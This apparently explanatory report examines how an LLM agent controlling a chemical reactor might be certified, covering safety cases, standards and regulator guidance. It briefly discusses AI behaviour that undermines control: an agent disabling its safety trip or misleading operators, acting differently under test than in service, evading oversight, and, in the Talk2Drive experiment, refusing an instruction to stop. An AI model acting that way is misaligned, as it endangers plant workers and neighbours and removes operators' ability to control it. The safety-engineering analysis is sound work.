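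Under the original Act, these rules would have applied to product safety components from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the supporting standards were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Council and the Parliament agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. The same package deals with the overlap between the Act and the Machinery Regulation, so machine makers may end up meeting the AI requirements through the machinery rules.

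The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the harmonised standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only that October, and the two bodies then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Testing organisations are still working out their methods. Germany's TÜV companies have set up a joint AI laboratory to develop quality criteria and test procedures, according to *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026).

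### Automated driving and critical infrastructure

UN rules, which many countries adopt into national law, already use safety arguments backed by evidence for automated driving. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, and requires the approval authority to audit the maker's safety concept as well as test the car. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation covering automated driving more broadly. It would require the maker to have a safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in use. The draft focuses on how the car drives rather than the kind of software inside it, so a car driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model could qualify if its maker could support the safety case.

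Operators of power stations, waterworks and chemical plants have more direct advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It concludes that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance specifies that "safety" here means functional safety.

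The agencies specialise in cybersecurity and, in the FBI's case, law enforcement. None of them licenses chemical plants, and their guidance is not binding. But an assessor who approved an LLM at usage level A1 would have to explain why the guidance did not apply.

The guidance does not rule out the reactor agent at level C, but it advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved and to keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. An agent that sets feed rates all night unsupervised goes against the first recommendation. CISA also tells operators to ask vendors where a model runs, whether it can work without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch it off. Vendors should report any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

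Nuclear regulators have been less specific. The British, Canadian and American regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in September 2024, but these cover AI in general and do not specify whether an LLM may control anything.

### What certificates cover so far

No certification body appears to have published a certificate under IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or ISO 13849 for an LLM that performs a safety function. Several approvals are similar enough to be mistaken for one.

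Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate covers the company's policies and procedures for managing risk. A deployer could use it as weak evidence that the developer keeps orderly records, but the auditors did not test whether Claude chooses safe feed rates.

In the same month, NVIDIA announced that version 6.0 of DriveOS, the operating system for its car computers, conformed to ASIL D, pending release of the certificate. A driving model runs on top of this software, so certification would help show that another program cannot corrupt the model's memory, but not that the model recognises pedestrians.

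UpDoc's clearance comes closest of the three to a safety decision, but conventional software computes the dose. The clearance is also legal permission for one device with one intended use, not a certificate of conformity to a functional safety standard.

In APA-OTS's *Sicherheit wird zum Schlüsselfaktor für KI* (2026), a joint venture of TÜV Austria advertises more general services, including independent AI audits, robustness analyses and preparation for the AI Act. A report from such an audit could be useful evidence, but a buyer could mistake it for a functional safety certificate because it carries the TÜV name. The buyer should check which component and version the auditors examined, and for what function.

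### How a safety case works

Where no standard fits, the deployer has to argue that the system is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows the British defence ministry in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents in the 1980s. Regulators had found that detailed rules fall behind when technology changes quickly, so they set the goal and left the operator to show how the plant would meet it.

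A safety case has claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the reactor, one claim might be that a wrong set-point from the agent will burst the vessel at most once in 10,000 years. The evidence might be the trip's test records and laboratory measurements of the reaction's heat. The argument would be that the trip stops the reaction before the pressure becomes dangerous, and that the trip fails rarely enough to support the claim.

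A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. It can attack any of the three parts:

- The claim may be false because the agent can also open the valve of a second tank, which nobody considered.
- The evidence may be poor because the laboratory used fresh solvent and the plant uses recycled solvent with impurities.
- The argument may fail even though the claim about the trip and the test records are accurate, because pressure rises too late for closing the feed to help.

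For each defeater, the deployer has to change the design, find better evidence or explain why the doubt does not matter. An assessor looks for defeaters that the deployer missed.

Habli and colleagues write that safety cases can turn into a paper exercise, a problem that the official review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006. They also acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Industries use them because the approach seems sensible, although nobody has measured the benefit.

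### UL 4600 and the BIG argument

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 for autonomous products that run without human supervision, is built around a safety case. It lists the topics the case has to address, including machine learning, and an independent assessor checks the case. The maker has to choose and defend the pass marks, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, because the standard doesn't set any.

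UL 4600 also calls for the maker to attach measurements to claims, so that someone notices when a claim stops being true. For the reactor, the maker could track the number of trip demands, which shows when the agent errs more often than the safety case assumes.

York's BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") arranges the safety case in layers. The top layer is ethical and includes the question of who benefits and who bears the risk. The reactor's owner gains from faster batches, while operators and neighbours would suffer from an explosion. The next layer covers the safety of the whole system, inside and outside its intended operating conditions. The lowest layers cover the AI models, using AMLAS for models trained for one purpose and a separate argument for general-purpose models.

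Habli and colleagues illustrate the connection between the layers with a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes are dangerous. Clinicians had made large changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. To meet a requirement derived from this hazard, the researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%.

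The buyer of an LLM can do this only in its own further training. For the original model, the York argument uses a different claim, that the model's general capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, either because the model lacks the capability to cause them or because controls contain it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that leading developers increasingly write safety cases of this kind. But these cases mostly concern misuse, such as help with biological weapons, or models that evade oversight. They do not consider a particular deployment, so even an excellent one may have no bearing on feed rates.

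### Two safety cases for the reactor agent

The table sets out what an assessor would need for two designs. In the first, the agent chooses the temperature and feed rate, and a conventional trip protects the vessel. In the second, the agent replaces the trip's logic and decides when to close the shut-off valve.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Can anyone produce it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
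| **Agent outside the safety function** | | | |
| The agent can affect the plant only through two set-points | Network drawings, tool list, attempts to break out | Deployer | Yes |
| The deployer knows which set-points are dangerous | Hazard analysis and heat measurements | Deployer | Yes, for a well-understood reaction |
| The protection acts in time | Calculations and tests with the real valves | Deployer | Yes, if instruments can detect the hazard early enough |
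| The trip reaches its SIL | Failure data, code review, inspection records | Deployer and equipment makers | Yes |
| The agent cannot disable the trip | Separate sensors, locked settings, control of overrides | Deployer | Yes for the equipment, less certainly for people whom the agent misleads |
| Demands are no more frequent than assumed | A worst-case assumption, or operating records | Deployer | Yes with the worst case, but a low rate takes years to show |
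| **Agent inside the safety function** | | | |
| The specification covers every situation | A complete list of inputs and correct decisions | Deployer | Only for a fixed list of numerical inputs |
| The training data suit the task | Origin, accuracy and coverage of the data | Model developer | No, because nobody collected web text for this purpose |
| The agent fails rarely enough | About 2,700 realistic demands without a failure | Deployer | Perhaps in a simulator with numerical inputs, but not with free text |
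| It behaves in service as it did in tests | A way to exclude different behaviour under test | Deployer and model developer | No accepted method |
| No other function of the model overrides the trip decision | A full account of how the weights produce decisions | Nobody | No |
| It answers in time | Measured response times, and a timer that closes the valve | Deployer | Yes, for late answers |
| The computer fails rarely enough | Hardware failure rates | Equipment makers | Yes |
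| The model stays the same | Archived weights, or a contract for a fixed version | Deployer or model developer | Yes with downloaded weights |

Most of the evidence for the first design belongs to the deployer or to companies that already supply the safety market. The case would still fail if a reaction could run away before the pressure rises, or if an operator could bypass the trip on the agent's advice, but engineers can respond to both problems with equipment and procedures they understand.

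The second design needs every claim in its half of the table, and several have no evidence. Strong evidence for the other claims cannot make up for this. Even with certified hardware and a perfect archive of the weights, the agent's decisions would still be unexplained. The timer does not help much either, because it closes the valve when an answer is late but not when the agent gives a wrong answer on time.

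More openness from the developer would fill only some of the gaps. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds its own case on those of its suppliers. A model developer could supply a module containing its data records and internal test failures, but not an explanation of what the weights do, because it does not have one.

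Feakins and colleagues marked part of their steering argument as incomplete because they could not explain how a safety monitor for the model would work. An assessor should see this as the method working properly, since anyone making a safety case honestly must be able to finish it without concluding that the system is safe.

### LLMs as authors and reviewers of safety cases

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so developers have tried using LLMs to write parts of it or suggest defeaters. Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed this work for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 publications, eight of which described a study of whether the idea works.

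Some studies tested the model on safety-case notation, for instance by asking how many kinds of element a diagram can contain. The answers are in online manuals, and answering correctly does not show that a model can judge whether a reactor is safe.

Other studies checked whether a model could reproduce human work. In one, an LLM had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it completely identified more than half. But the examples were published before the models were trained, so a model may have been repeating text it had seen. They were also small and academic, with little of the detail a real certification requires.

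Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown the tools to be effective and that the tools were still experimental. They also question the expected savings. Most of the effort in a safety case goes into thinking, and engineers may do less of it when a tool produces fluent text for them. Reviewing a machine's argument is a different task from writing one, and nobody had measured how well people review such arguments.

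The review dates from May 2025, and current models would very likely find more defeaters. Finding more would not answer the objection about familiar examples, or show that engineers using the tool produce safer designs. A fair test would give one group of engineers an LLM and another a printed checklist of common defeaters, then compare how many planted faults each group found in an unpublished design. Until someone runs such a test, an LLM seems more useful for adding doubts to a human-written case than for removing them. A pointless doubt takes an engineer a few minutes to dismiss, while a persuasive but wrong reassurance could leave a hazard in the plant.

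### Three views of how to certify learned components

The dependability researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler, well-understood guards. The opposite approach, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, tries to gain confidence in the model itself. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they say attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they call the wrong direction.

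They are particularly sceptical of guardrails that consist of instructions to the model, and compare them to a fox guarding the henhouse. They want guards like the reactor's trip. A driverless car is harder to guard, because a guard that prevents collisions has to recognise other road users and may need machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest using diversity and several layers of defence to reduce how much each learned part has to be trusted.

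Standards committees have mostly extended existing standards with requirements for AI. ISO/IEC TS 22440, ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's learning assurance all do this. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, in NASA's software handbook, adds expectations on evaluation, uncertainty and human oversight to the existing guidance. Common requirements let an assessor compare two products and stop a developer from leaving out an awkward subject. But a committee can require a property that nobody knows how to show a system has, which is close to Ladkin's objection to deep networks.

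UL 4600 and the York group rely more on argued cases. This suits new technology because a developer can use whatever evidence the system allows. It also puts a heavy burden on the assessor, who is paid by the developer and has to find the flaws in an argument the developer chose, often while knowing less about the product. The word "grounded" in the name of the York group's argument refers to established practice, which the group does not want to discard.

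For the reactor, the three views lead to almost the same design. Under all three, the agent could choose set-points behind an independent trip, but none currently offers a way to certify the agent as the trip. The views differ more over driverless cars and other systems that a simple guard cannot protect. Those systems seem to need an argued safety case for now, but regulators could reasonably require every case to cover a common list of topics and require measurements after release.

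### The comparison with human operators

In February 2025, members of an international mailing list on system safety argued about LLMs in control systems. One member objected that no prescribed measures exist for evaluating an LLM's safety integrity, that even its creators do not understand its behaviour, and that its developers have no specification that anyone could validate. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, Jones (2025) replied to each objection that "the same can be said about humans."

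A correspondent complained to Derek Jones, who studies evidence in software engineering, that a safety case rests on experts' belief in prescribed methods. Jones replied that this seems to be true of non-LLM systems too. He is partly right, because nobody has measured how much each technique recommended in IEC 61508 reduces dangerous failures. But LLMs have no record in safety functions comparable to the one conventional software has, notably in aviation.

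People are also opaque, and in some ways an LLM is easier to examine. A deployer can put the same frozen agent through 3,000 simulated cooling failures, replay any mistake exactly, and change one word of the input to see the effect. No human operator could be tested this way, and an operator may perform worse at four in the morning than in the qualifying exam.

But tests of people work partly because examiners already know what people are like. A driving examiner can watch a learner for 40 minutes and assume that someone who can park and read signs will also recognise a child in an unusual coat. An assessor cannot make the same kind of assumption about an LLM, because its abilities do not come in the combinations we are used to in people. In the Talk2Drive experiment, a model that handled complicated requests refused a plain instruction to stop.

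Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a chemical supplier sends a misleading notice to 200 plants, and the human operator at each has a 1% chance of acting on it, so about two plants would be in danger. If all 200 plants run the same frozen agent with similar readings, the notice may mislead nearly all of them or none. The average number of plants endangered per notice could be the same, but one bad notice could cause accidents at many sites on the same day.

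The comparison with a human operator also justifies much less credit for the agent than its supporters might hope, because safety engineers already know how to deal with an operator whose reasoning they can't inspect. Even at the best rate in HSE's guidance, one failure in a hundred alarms, an operator fails about nine times too often to replace the reactor's trip, so plants employ operators and install a trip as well.
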